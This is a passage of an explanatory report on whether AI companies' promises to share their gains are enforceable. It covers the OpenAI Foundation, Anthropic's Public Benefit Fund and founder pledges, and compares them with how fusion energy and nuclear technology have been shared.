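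An attorney general could still raise some of these questions. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring many claims about charitable assets, and he reserved all his rights in the agreement with OpenAI. He also conditioned his decision not to object on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him. But he has already reviewed the restructuring and let it proceed, so he would probably need new evidence.

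The time limit makes it hard to enforce a promise about a technology that takes decades to develop. In 2019 OpenAI had very little revenue, and a donor who complained about losing future billions would have sounded fanciful. By 2024 the money was real, but the jury thought it was too late to sue. If a company moves away from its purpose gradually, no single change may be large enough to make someone sue in time.

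### What the Foundation has given away

By the end of 2025, the Foundation was the largest charity in the United States by assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which valued its shares at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. The total is about $20 for each person on Earth. The Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year.

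The OpenAI Foundation's giving has since grown quickly. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in December that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars (*OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, 2026).

In April 2026 the Foundation began a programme to use AI against Alzheimer's disease. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific data that any researcher could use. One project will build open datasets for predicting how the body absorbs potential drugs, since 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials. Better data could help patients everywhere, including in countries with no AI industry.

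OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 American nonprofits that will share $50 million, or about $300,000 each, to explore how AI can help with local services, arts and journalism. They do not have to use OpenAI's products. The Foundation is also working with the Rockefeller Foundation on a $50 million programme, open to cities around the world, to improve public services.

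Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the Foundation had initially committed $25 billion to medical research and to making society more resilient to AI. The commitment has no published deadline, and at the recent rate of about $1.5 billion a year in approved grants, it would take nearly 17 years to fulfil. Because the promise is the Foundation's own, nobody outside it has an obvious right to demand the money.

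American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation doesn't count as a private foundation, but if the rule applied, it would have to give away more than $8 billion a year. Its recent rate is about 0.9% of its assets. A slow start is reasonable, because the Foundation had almost no money until October 2025 and its wealth consists of shares that are hard to sell. If the shares rise quickly in value, waiting could also let it give away more later, though too late to help people who die of malaria this year.

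### The planned listing

A stock market listing would make it easier for the Foundation to use its shares to fund grants. *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that OpenAI took the first formal step toward a listing in June. In September, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026), investors offered to buy shares privately at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. Investor interest then fell short of OpenAI's hopes. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by December OpenAI was seeking no more than $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had moved the listing to the first half of 2027.

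Sales of shares to new investors have already reduced the Foundation's stake in the company to roughly 22.5%. If the investors pay a fair price, the Foundation loses no money, because it owns a smaller part of a more valuable company. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, its stake would be worth about $280 billion, more than twice its value at closing. But if OpenAI keeps selling shares to pay for computing, the Foundation's percentage will keep falling, and so will the public's share of any later gains, unless the warrant pays off.

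The Foundation would keep its right to appoint the directors after a listing, but OpenAI would gain many new shareholders who had paid a high price and wanted a return. Delaware law generally lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue over its failure to balance profit and purpose if together they own 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A listing could therefore give someone with $2 million of OpenAI stock a right to sue that nearly everyone else OpenAI has promised to benefit would still lack.

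## What Anthropic and other share pledges bind their makers to do

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has never been a charity. It is a public benefit corporation with ordinary investors, and no nonprofit owns a controlling stake for an attorney general to protect. It has promised to share its gains mainly by pledging shares. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on 18 October, committed 5% of the company's shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with more to follow if the company's value rose. Together with earlier pledges by co-founders and employees, this brought the total to roughly 20% of the company.

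At November's offer price of $83 a share, 20% of Anthropic was worth about $300 billion, slightly more than the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI. But an outsider could enforce payment of very little of that.

### The first 5%

Anthropic made the contribution subject to its stockholders' approval. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that the company had put 846.8 million shares into the fund, citing its registration statement of 26 October. That suggests the stockholders had approved, but Lichtenberg does not mention a vote. SmartAsset's investor guide, *Anthropic IPO*, still described the contribution as a plan after the shares had started trading. If the vote took place before the listing, the people who bought shares in November had no part in it, though they could read about the fund before they bought.

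The fund's 846.8 million shares were worth about $75 billion at the 20 November closing price of $88.91 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), or about $9 for each person on Earth. Because Anthropic sold so many new shares in the offering, the same shares now make up only about 4.7% of the company.

The money could go to nonprofits or directly to "specific populations". Anthropic's example is workers whose jobs AI has made less secure. Anthropic had already committed $200 million to research on that problem, and it wants the fund to be able to try bolder approaches. But in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, restoring the income of cognitive workers takes about 9% of GDP a year, and the whole $75 billion fund would cover about ten days of that.

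By 21 October, Anthropic had not named the fund's recipients or overseers or set a payment schedule, but it said it would publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO*, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, is separate from the fund and does not run it (Kahn, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, 2026).

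### Two readings of the growth rule

Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. Each 50% could be measured from the baseline, which would put the first steps at 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 times the baseline, or from the previous step, which would put them at 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4 times the baseline.

Let v be the company's value divided by the baseline. On the first reading, the fund's percentage is

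5 + 2 × (v − 1) / 0.5

and on the second it is

5 + 2 × ln(v) / ln(1.5)

with the number of steps, the part after "2 ×", rounded down to a whole number.

| Value, as a multiple of the baseline | Each step is half the baseline | Steps compound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9% | 7% |
| 3 | 13% | 9% |
| 5 | 21% | 11% |
| 10 | 41% | 15% |
| 25 | 101% | 19% |

When the company is worth three times the baseline, the fund holds 13% on the first reading, after four steps, or 9% on the second, after two. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, the company would be worth $4.5 trillion and the difference between the two stakes would be $180 billion.

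Anthropic's wording fits the first reading a little better, since it measures the increase from a fixed baseline. But under that reading, the fund would be due more shares than exist at 25 times the baseline, so the company would need either a cap or the second reading. Such growth is unlikely from here, but Anthropic's value rose nearly 16-fold between March 2025 and May 2026.

Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline when it announced the fund. If the baseline is the $965 billion at which investors valued the company in May, the offering, at about $1.5 trillion, already passed the first step, and the board could add 2% now. If it is the offering value, the first step is at $2.25 trillion. The steps also depend on whether "value" means the share price or the value of the whole company. Anthropic raised about $117 billion after fees in November, which made the company more valuable without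 making any existing share worth more.

All of this is at the board's discretion. A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Announces 'Public Benefit Fund', Committing 5% of Its Shares* (2026) calls the extra 2% an "option", which is fair because the board can let every step pass without breaking a promise. By contrast, OpenAI's old profit cap required payment once an investor reached it, although the board could renegotiate the cap.

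### A fund inside the company

The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic fully owns. The owner of an LLC can write almost any rules for it. Unless those rules prevent it, a sole owner can generally replace the managers, change the purpose, or close the LLC and take back whatever it holds.

When a company moves shares into a subsidiary, its other shareholders lose nothing until the subsidiary gives the shares away. Suppose a company is worth $100 and has 100 shares, five held by a fund the company owns and 95 by outsiders. While the fund keeps its five shares, the outsiders together own the whole company, and each of their shares is backed by about $1.05. If the fund gives its shares to a hospital, each share is backed by $1, and the outsiders have given up $5 in total.

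If the fund is to spend much, it will have to sell its shares, give them away or borrow against them. One heading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is "There Will Be No Dividends", and without dividends the fund cannot rely on income from its shares as Norway's fund can.

The fund will have no say in how Anthropic is run. Its shares are Class N, which have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but almost no votes. Delaware law would also generally stop a company from voting its own stock through a subsidiary. Class N shares usually turn into voting Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer gets them, so a charity that received some would probably get votes, though not many, since all the Class A shares together have 49.9% of the votes.

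If Anthropic had given the shares to a charity instead, it could not take them back. The charity's directors would have to use them for its purpose, and a state attorney general could sue if they didn't. The charity would also file public tax returns. LLCs have fewer disclosure duties, EconoTimes noted, citing an Associated Press report. An attorney general who thought Anthropic's fund was giving too little would need another ground to sue, such as fraud, because a company is normally free to keep its own property.

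Anthropic could make the fund much more binding without turning it into a charity. It could appoint an independent manager whose consent it would need to take shares back, or sign a contract promising a named outside body a set number of shares each year. Such a contract would resemble a windfall clause, and the outside body could sue to enforce it.

### Where the 20% comes from

The fund is only a quarter of the total. According to Lichtenberg, the seven co-founders own about 240 million shares each, or 1.68 billion together. They have pledged to give away 80% of these, or about 1.34 billion shares. The fund's 846.8 million shares were about 5% of the company, so there were about 16.9 billion shares at that point. The founders' pledge therefore comes to about 8% of the company, which leaves about 7% for employees' pledges and Anthropic's matching shares.

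| Part | Share of the company | Worth at $83 a share | What makes it binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 5% | $70 billion | Nothing known, while Anthropic owns the fund |
| Co-founders' pledge | about 8% | $112 billion | No publicly known contract |
| Employees' pledges and matching | about 7% | about $100 billion | Completed gifts are final; promises depend on their terms |

The last row is simply what remains of a round number, so it could easily be a percentage point too high or too low.

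ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reported that about half of the company's employees take part in the matching programme, which may be the most secure part of the 20%. Many donors in technology companies move shares into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. They can't take the shares back afterwards. Whether a promise to move shares later is binding depends on what the donor signed. The matching has also begun to cost the other shareholders money, as it accounted for the $2 billion of charges in the third quarter.

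Unlike a donor who makes a written promise to a particular charity, a founder who publicly promises to give away 80% of a fortune, without naming a charity or a date, has not given anyone a clear right to collect. The founders may well mean it, but a founder could wait 40 years, or change their mind after a divorce or a quarrel with the other founders, and a court would probably have nothing to enforce.

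The pledge would reduce the founders' wealth but take away very little of their power. A company they own holds Anthropic's single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. Lichtenberg calculated that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say in how the Class F share is voted. That share disappears only when fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the company that holds it for 90 days. Anyone who worries more about concentrated power than concentrated wealth will therefore find the 80% pledge less impressive.

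### What the trust can compel

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can have up to five trustees, and one seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is a former managing director of GiveWell. Another trustee is Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair. Anthropic says the trustees own none of its stock and are paid only for their time. They choose their own successors in consultation with the company.

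The trust's power comes from a special share that lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders can choose the other three by themselves through the general vote. Four directors are enough to add 2% to the fund at each step or to write stricter rules for it. The trust can't order them to do either, but it can replace directors who refuse. Any new directors would have their own legal duties to the company.

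The trust's majority of four seats out of seven is less secure in practice than it appears. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that one of the trust's four seats was empty in early October. That left three directors on each side, and Anthropic's chief executive could break a tie. According to Zinner, the trust also needs additional approval under the new charter for its choice in one of the four seats. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. They would also bear much of the cost of any extra generosity, although many of them have pledged to give away a large part of their shares.

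The trust agreement was not public when loops wrote, so outsiders could not read all the rules that bind the trustees. Anthropic has said that the company may enforce the agreement, as may groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The public could not sue the trustees for neglecting humanity's interests.

### What public benefit status can compel

Anthropic says in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

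The duty to balance does not require any particular result. Suppose the directors consider paying $10 billion to people who have lost their jobs to Claude. If they study the idea, have no personal stake in it and reasonably conclude that the money would do more good in research, they have met their duty even though the workers get nothing. Under Delaware law, directors of such a company also owe no duty to members of the public just because those people have an interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders with enough shares can sue over a failure to balance, and most of them bought the shares to make money.

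The status is more useful for what it allows. If the directors of an ordinary company gave away 5% of it, they would have to explain how this helped the stockholders in the long run. Anthropic's directors can say that such a gift serves the company's purpose, which makes it much harder for a stockholder to stop them.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, shows how easily a company can give up benefit corporation status. It began as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024, the year Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The public learned of the change only in August 2025. Customers, neighbours and others whom the status was supposed to protect had no right to vote on dropping it. xAI later became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

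Anthropic would find it harder to drop its public benefit purpose. Since 2020, a Delaware company has been able to do so with the support of its board and a majority of the voting shares, unless its charter requires more. Anthropic's founders have that majority. But the trust elects most of the board, and the directors it elects could refuse to propose the change.

### A share for every child

In October 2026 Musk offered a share of SpaceX for each American child. There are about 73 million Americans under 18, so every $100 in the share price would add $7.3 billion to the cost.

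A promise of one share doesn't fix how much a child would get. If SpaceX split each of its shares into ten before the gift, the child would get a tenth as much. People who announce a gift can also generally change their minds until they hand it over, because the recipients have given nothing in return, so a parent who sued Musk for an undelivered share would probably lose.

Once the shares were delivered, each child would own one outright in their own name, and neither Musk nor SpaceX could take it back. No laid-off worker has nearly as strong a right to money from Anthropic's fund. The share's value would also rise with the company's, without a board having to approve the gain. But one share each would do little to spread control of SpaceX, and the offer leaves out American adults and every child abroad, though AI may well put some of those children's parents out of work.

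| | Anthropic's first 5% | Anthropic's further 2% steps | Co-founders' pledge | Musk's offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes | Anthropic | Nobody, until the board decides | Each co-founder, morally | Musk, morally |
| To whom | Its own fund, then undecided recipients | The same fund | Recipients not yet named | American children |
| How much | 846.8 million shares | 2% of the company for each step | 80% of their Anthropic shares | One share each |
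| What triggers payment | A decision to spend | A rise in value and a board vote | The founder's decision | Delivery by Musk |
| Who can change the terms | Anthropic, unless the fund's rules prevent it | The board | The founder | Musk, until delivery |
| Who can sue | No recipient, before a binding grant | No recipient | Probably nobody, before a written promise to a charity | Probably nobody, before delivery |

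### The case for flexible giving

Anthropic says it chose an LLC so that it could switch between forms of giving. This reason is stronger for an AI company than for most donors, because nobody knows which jobs AI will eliminate or how quickly. A charity can pay people who are poor or in distress, but it would struggle to justify paying a laid-off programmer who owns a house outright. An LLC could pay every laid-off programmer in a city without asking about their savings, or invest in a business that retrained them.

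A company also has a tax reason to wait. It can deduct gifts worth up to 10% of its taxable profit each year and carry any excess forward for only five years, so a company with little taxable profit would waste most of the deduction on a $75 billion gift. If it gave the shares away gradually as profits grew, it could afford to give more.

But the same flexibility would let the fund spend money in ways that help Anthropic. For example, it could buy $1 billion worth of Claude subscriptions for schools. The pupils might benefit, but the money would go back to the company, which would also gain young users. Tax law strictly limits dealings between a private foundation and the people who control it. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that payments outside conventional charity could make the fund's public benefit harder to judge.

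### The charge of public relations

Anthropic announced the pledge eight days before it published its registration statement and a month before its shares began trading. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, reported it in the context of the coming share sale and increasingly negative public reactions to AI. A company in that position has obvious reasons to look generous. It wants customers and staff to like it, and it would much rather give up 5% voluntarily than be forced to give up half, as Senator Sanders wants.

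A promise made for selfish reasons can still have value. O'Keefe and colleagues expected goodwill to be one of the main reasons a company would sign a windfall clause. Announcing the fund before the sale was also fairer to investors than announcing it afterwards, because new shareholders could factor the possible dilution into the price they paid.

But the offering gave the public no extra way to enforce the pledge. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus if they lose money as a result. If Anthropic never gave away any shares from the fund, its investors would be better off, so they would have no loss to claim.

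Giving away $75 billion would be far too expensive to make sense as publicity, but the pledge would cost Anthropic almost nothing if the shares stayed in the fund. The best evidence of the company's intentions will therefore be how many shares leave the fund and who gets them. Anthropic has promised to publish a public benefit report and the fund's valuation milestones. It could also commit to a minimum payout. If the fund paid out 5% a year, as private foundations generally must, it would give away about $3.8 billion in its first year, more than twice the annual rate at which the OpenAI Foundation has recently approved grants.

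## Whether fusion energy would be shared any differently

No company has yet sold electricity from fusion, so there are no profits to share. But the leading fusion companies already have owners and customers, and governments have regulated who may use nuclear technology since 1946. Some of those rules were far stricter than any that AI companies face today.

### Where fusion stands

To get energy from fusion, engineers have to heat light atomic nuclei to more than 100 million degrees Celsius and hold them together long enough for many to fuse. They usually use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. They measure progress by Q, the energy the fuel releases divided by the energy used to heat it.

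According to *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), only the National Ignition Facility, an American government laboratory that fires lasers at a tiny fuel capsule, has achieved a Q above 1. In one shot in 2025, it got 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a Q of about 4. But the lasers took roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, about 35 times what the fuel released.

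| Project | Funding | Aim | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion, Washington state | Helion, which has raised over $1.5 billion | 50 megawatts (MW) of electricity | 2028 or 2029 |
| SPARC, Massachusetts | Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which has raised $4 billion | Q above 10, no electricity | 2027 |
| ARC, Virginia | The same company | 400 MW of electricity | Early 2030s |
| STEP, England | British government, £2.5 billion promised | At least 100 MW of electricity | 2040 |
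| ITER, France | The European Union and six countries | Q of 10, no electricity | 2039 with deuterium and tritium |

Helion has the earliest target date and the most doubters. Its machine fires two rings of plasma, or very hot gas, into each other and draws electricity directly from the plasma as it expands, without boiling water to turn a turbine. Helion hopes to recover 95% of the electricity it puts in, so fusion would have to supply only the missing 5% before the plant had electricity to sell. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* notes that Helion once expected to produce net electricity by 2024, and that nobody has published results showing that its latest prototype does so. John Slough, a co-founder who has since left, thinks the plasma will become unstable before enough of it fuses. David Kirtley, the chief executive, replies that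 the pulses are too short for many instabilities to grow.

In February 2026, Kirtley told Fortune (2026) that Helion was still on schedule to supply the grid in 2028. By September, Neuhauser reported in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (2026) that the company was hedging.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems uses a better-understood design, the tokamak, which is a doughnut-shaped magnetic machine. It has also published more about its design. In June, the company announced five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of ARC, its planned power plant (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). It still has to finish SPARC, its demonstration machine, and show that the machine works.

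Fusion is a small industry compared with AI. Fusion companies raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026 and $14.24 billion over six years, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). Anthropic raised about eight times the six-year total in its November share sale. The American Nuclear Society's *Funding growth for private fusion companies* (2025) reported that American companies had received about 53% of the world's private fusion money by September 2025, with China second.

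In the industry association's latest survey, 71% of companies expected a fusion plant to sell electricity by the 2030s (Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026)), though companies that are raising money have good reason to sound confident. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, considers a pilot plant feasible in the 2030s. Even if one is built, it might be too expensive to build again.

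### Cheap fuel and expensive plants

Deuterium comes from water, and a large fusion plant would use only a few hundred kilograms of fuel a year. Most of the cost is in the plant. Suppose a plant costs $6,000 per kilowatt of capacity, lasts 30 years and runs 85% of the time. If its investors need a return of 5% a year, its electricity has to sell for about 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) to repay them, before the cost of staff and repairs.

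Fission shows that cheap fuel doesn't guarantee cheap power. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Uranium fuel costs less than a cent per kWh, but the two newest American reactors, in Georgia, cost about $35 billion, or roughly $16,000 per kilowatt of capacity. The state's electricity customers paid for much of that through their bills.

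Fusion also has to compete with other sources of power. New solar farms worldwide produced power for an average of about 4 cents per kWh in 2024, but they don't produce it at night. If the cheapest reliable alternative costs 7 cents, nobody gains anything from fusion at 9 cents, while fusion at 4 cents leaves 3 cents to divide between the plant's owner and its customers.

A household that uses 10,000 kWh a year would save $300 if fusion made its power 3 cents per kWh cheaper, but in many wholesale markets it would save nothing at first. Every plant in these markets receives the price of the most expensive plant needed to meet demand, so if a gas plant sets the price at 7 cents, a fusion plant gets 7 cents too. At 3 cents of profit per kWh, a 400 MW fusion plant would make its owner about $89 million a year. The household would start to save once there were enough fusion plants to meet demand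 without gas.

Where a utility has a legal monopoly, a regulator usually sets prices to cover the utility's costs and an approved return. Customers then get the $300, but they also risk paying for a plant that goes over budget. No such regulator sets prices for AI. Even if electricity were free at the plant, the household would still have to pay to maintain the wires. If the wires and other costs account for 7 of the 17 cents it pays per kWh, it would still owe $700 a year.

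Patents will probably not let one company take most of the gains from fusion. The industry survey covered 56 companies that use several very different methods, so a rival can often work around a patent. A patent filed in 2025 also expires in 2045, perhaps before most countries have a fusion plant. The supply of tritium, a fuel for some fusion plants, might be a bigger bottleneck in the early years. Tritium barely exists in nature, and the world's civilian stock is only about 25 kilograms, mostly from Canadian reactors. Plants that use it will have to make their own, and nobody has yet shown that they can do so at the scale they need.

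### Sam Altman's stake in Helion

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, owns about a third of Helion. GeekWire (2026) reported from the Musk trial that his stake was worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025. He became Helion's chairman in 2015, invested $375 million in 2021, and left the board in March 2026. Helion's latest valuation at the end of 2025 was $5.4 billion, but investors valued it at $15.5 billion in June, according to *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (Mathur, 2026). If Altman neither bought nor sold shares, his stake rose to about $4.6 billion.

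Altman holds no direct shares in OpenAI, so he may gain more from its purchases than from its earnings. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reported his testimony that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion. The companies signed an agreement in 2024 that gives OpenAI a chance to buy power later, but it has not yet bought any. In March 2026 the companies were discussing the equivalent of 5,000 MW for OpenAI by 2030, according to The Star's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026). That is 100 times the planned capacity of Orion, whose reactor Helion had not begun assembling in February.

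If OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about 22.5% of OpenAI, would lose about $22 million and Altman's stake in Helion would gain about $30 million, ignoring tax. Altman testified that he took no part in the decision to proceed or in approving the terms. This is a real safeguard, but the OpenAI staff who negotiate with Helion still know that Altman is their boss. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also has a stake in Helion. A U.S. House committee has asked Altman for documents, partly to check that money given to charity has not raised the value of companies that OpenAI's leaders own.

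### Other owners and the first customers

President Trump may soon have a large personal financial stake in fusion too. Trump Media, which runs the social network Truth Social, plans to merge with the fusion company TAE Technologies in a deal that TAE Technologies (2025) valued at more than $6 billion. Trump Media (2026) said that its shareholders would vote on the merger on 14 December and that each company's shareholders would own about half of the combined company. Trump's trust held about 41% of Trump Media when the companies announced the deal, so it would own about a fifth of the new company. His administration funds fusion research and regulates fusion plants.

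Ordinary savers own a little of the industry. Pension funds and sovereign wealth funds have invested in Commonwealth Fusion Systems (World Nuclear News, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*, 2026), and General Fusion has become the first fusion company with publicly traded shares. American taxpayers may also get a small stake in Helion. The company is seeking up to $175 million in federal money to develop chips that can handle its machine's electrical pulses (Stiffler, *Fusion startup Helion lines up potential $175M CHIPS award*, 2026). The government would receive a minority stake in return (EconoTimes, *Helion Seeks Up to $175 Million in Federal Chip Funding*, 2026). At June's valuation, $175 million would buy about 1.1% of Helion.

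The first buyers of fusion power are mostly large companies. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to buy 50 MW from Helion, and the steelmaker Nucor agreed to develop a 500 MW plant with it. In 2025 Google agreed to buy 200 MW from Commonwealth Fusion Systems' ARC plant, half of the plant's output. Google is also an investor in Commonwealth. These contracts help pay for plants that would otherwise be too risky to build. Other customers benefit indirectly if data centres stop competing with them for power.

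No fusion company is publicly known to have made an enforceable promise to share its gains with the public. Helion's contract with Microsoft shows that a fusion company can make a binding promise when a customer insists on one. The contract specifies a quantity and a date, and Helion must pay penalties if it fails to deliver.

In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman proposed a tax that could have done some of this for the public. Large American companies would give 2.5% of their value each year, in shares, to a fund for all adult citizens. If the tax covered companies of Helion's size, Helion would owe about $390 million in the first year at June's valuation, or a little over $1 per American.

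### Nuclear patents in the United States

Congress went much further than taxing nuclear technology when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the federal government ownership of all the enriched uranium and plutonium in the country and nearly all the plants that made them. Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for producing these materials or making weapons. The new Atomic Energy Commission could let anyone use other important patented inventions in atomic energy for a reasonable fee. The Act's stated aims included raising the standard of living and strengthening competition, though both were secondary to defence.

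The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors. President Eisenhower feared that the few companies that had worked on the secret government programme would use their head start to build a patent monopoly, so Congress kept compulsory licences for patents of primary importance to atomic energy, at first for five years. It extended the period several times, and compulsory licensing now covers only patents applied for before September 1979. The law's definition of atomic energy is broad enough to include fusion, but the patents that today's fusion companies rely on are far too recent to be covered.

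The Commission appears never to have issued such a licence. The power may still have had some effect, because a company that knows it can be forced to license a patent is more likely to do so voluntarily. But General Electric and Westinghouse came to dominate the American reactor market. Building a reactor took experienced engineers and customers willing to risk large sums, and newcomers lacked both even when they had permission to use a patent. Newcomers faced a similar problem after the Bell decree.

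American law still has two weaker ways to make patent owners license their inventions. A court can order a company to license a nuclear patent if the company has deliberately used it to break antitrust law. The government can also require licences for inventions that came out of federally funded research if the owner fails to put them to use, but no agency used that power in the first 40 years after it was created.

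### The promise in Article IV

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all members agree to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge. Members able to help should do so with due consideration for the needs of developing areas.

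The treaty does not say how much help anyone owes. In 1974 India, which had not joined, tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tightened their rules, especially on technology for making bomb material. Many developing countries saw the tighter rules as a breach of Article IV. The exporters could reply that it covers only countries that keep their promise not to seek weapons.

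About 190 countries belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but only about 30 have nuclear power plants, and South Africa has the only working one in Africa. Poorer countries have generally had to buy their reactors. Russia agreed to lend Bangladesh about 90% of the $12.65 billion cost of its first two reactors.

The treaty's members have shared cheaper uses of nuclear technology more widely. In the 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency helped Zanzibar wipe out the tsetse fly, which spreads a deadly cattle disease, by releasing males sterilized with radiation. The agency's fund for such projects aims to raise about €90 million a year from voluntary contributions, little more than one euro cent for each person in the developing world.

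Article V was more specific about price. It promised countries without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use to dig canals and harbours. The charge was to be as low as possible and to exclude the cost of research. No country ever received these benefits, because the explosions turned out to have hardly any worthwhile uses.

Fusion plants should be easier to export than fission plants because they need no uranium. They would still need inspectors, since an operator could put uranium inside the machine and use the neutrons from fusion to turn it into plutonium.

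### How ITER divides costs and inventions

ITER is a giant tokamak under construction in southern France. Its members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, which together have about half the world's people. The EU pays about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each.

ITER's members contribute mostly parts instead of cash. This makes the reactor slower and more expensive to build, because parts from different continents have to fit together, but each member's companies learn to make them. Fusion for Energy's *Investment in fusion private sector initiatives reaches 13 billion EUR* reports that the EU has invested €6.8 billion in its contribution, and credits this investment with creating a strong European industry.

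Under the ITER agreement, signed in 2006, a member that invents something while making parts for the reactor must let the other members use the invention for free in publicly funded fusion research. If they want to use it in commercial plants, the inventing member must offer them a licence on terms at least as good as anyone else gets. India, which pays about 9% of the construction cost, therefore gets access to the inventions of all seven members. Countries outside the agreement, such as Malawi, have no such rights.

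| | Helion's contract with Microsoft | Article IV | ITER agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes | Helion | Countries able to help | Each member |
| To whom | Microsoft | The treaty's other members | The other members |
| How much | 50 MW | No amount | Free licences for public research, equal terms for commercial use |
| What triggers payment | A delivery date | Nothing specific | An invention made for ITER |
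| Who can change the terms | The two companies | The treaty's members | All the members together |
| Who can sue | Microsoft | Nobody, in practice | Members, if they agree on arbitration |

The ITER agreement is the best precedent for sharing fusion because it gives each member a definite claim, but it may not cover the most valuable inventions. In 2024 ITER's managers moved the start of operation with deuterium and tritium to 2039, years after Commonwealth Fusion Systems expects its ARC plant to be selling power. If that company or another private one succeeds first, the most valuable inventions will belong to its shareholders, and the other ITER members will have no special right to use them.

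### Fusion in poorer countries

About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, and cheap fuel would not help them much if they could not afford the plant. Electricity from the $6,000-per-kilowatt plant had to sell for 5.2 cents per kWh to give investors a 5% return. In a country where investors want 12%, electricity from an identical plant would have to sell for 10 cents.

Plant size is another obstacle. Engineers generally advise against letting one unit supply more than about a tenth of a grid's capacity, because its failure could black out the country. ARC would therefore need a grid of about 4,000 MW, and Malawi has roughly 500. A 50 MW machine like Orion would fit, so small factory-built plants could matter much more to Malawi than large ones. But a family there can already buy a small solar panel and a battery without waiting for a plant or a power line.

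Research on fusion has focused far more on physics than on who will receive the power. The MIT Energy Initiative's *The Role of Fusion Energy in a Decarbonized Electricity System* (2024) modelled worldwide demand and found that fusion's share of electricity by 2100 depends heavily on what the plants cost. *Towards Fusion Energy in the Industry 5.0 and Society 5.0 Context* (Carayannis, Draper and Bhaneja, 2021) called for a global commission to speed up fusion development. Neither work sets out who would be entitled to a plant or to the money to build one.

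Poor countries would share in one benefit of fusion without any agreement. If fusion replaced coal and gas in rich countries, the climate would warm less everywhere, and no company could charge a country like Malawi for that benefit or withhold it. Gas importers might also pay less as demand fell, but exporters such as Nigeria, which depends on oil and gas for most of its foreign earnings, would lose revenue.

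### Copying, speed and public money

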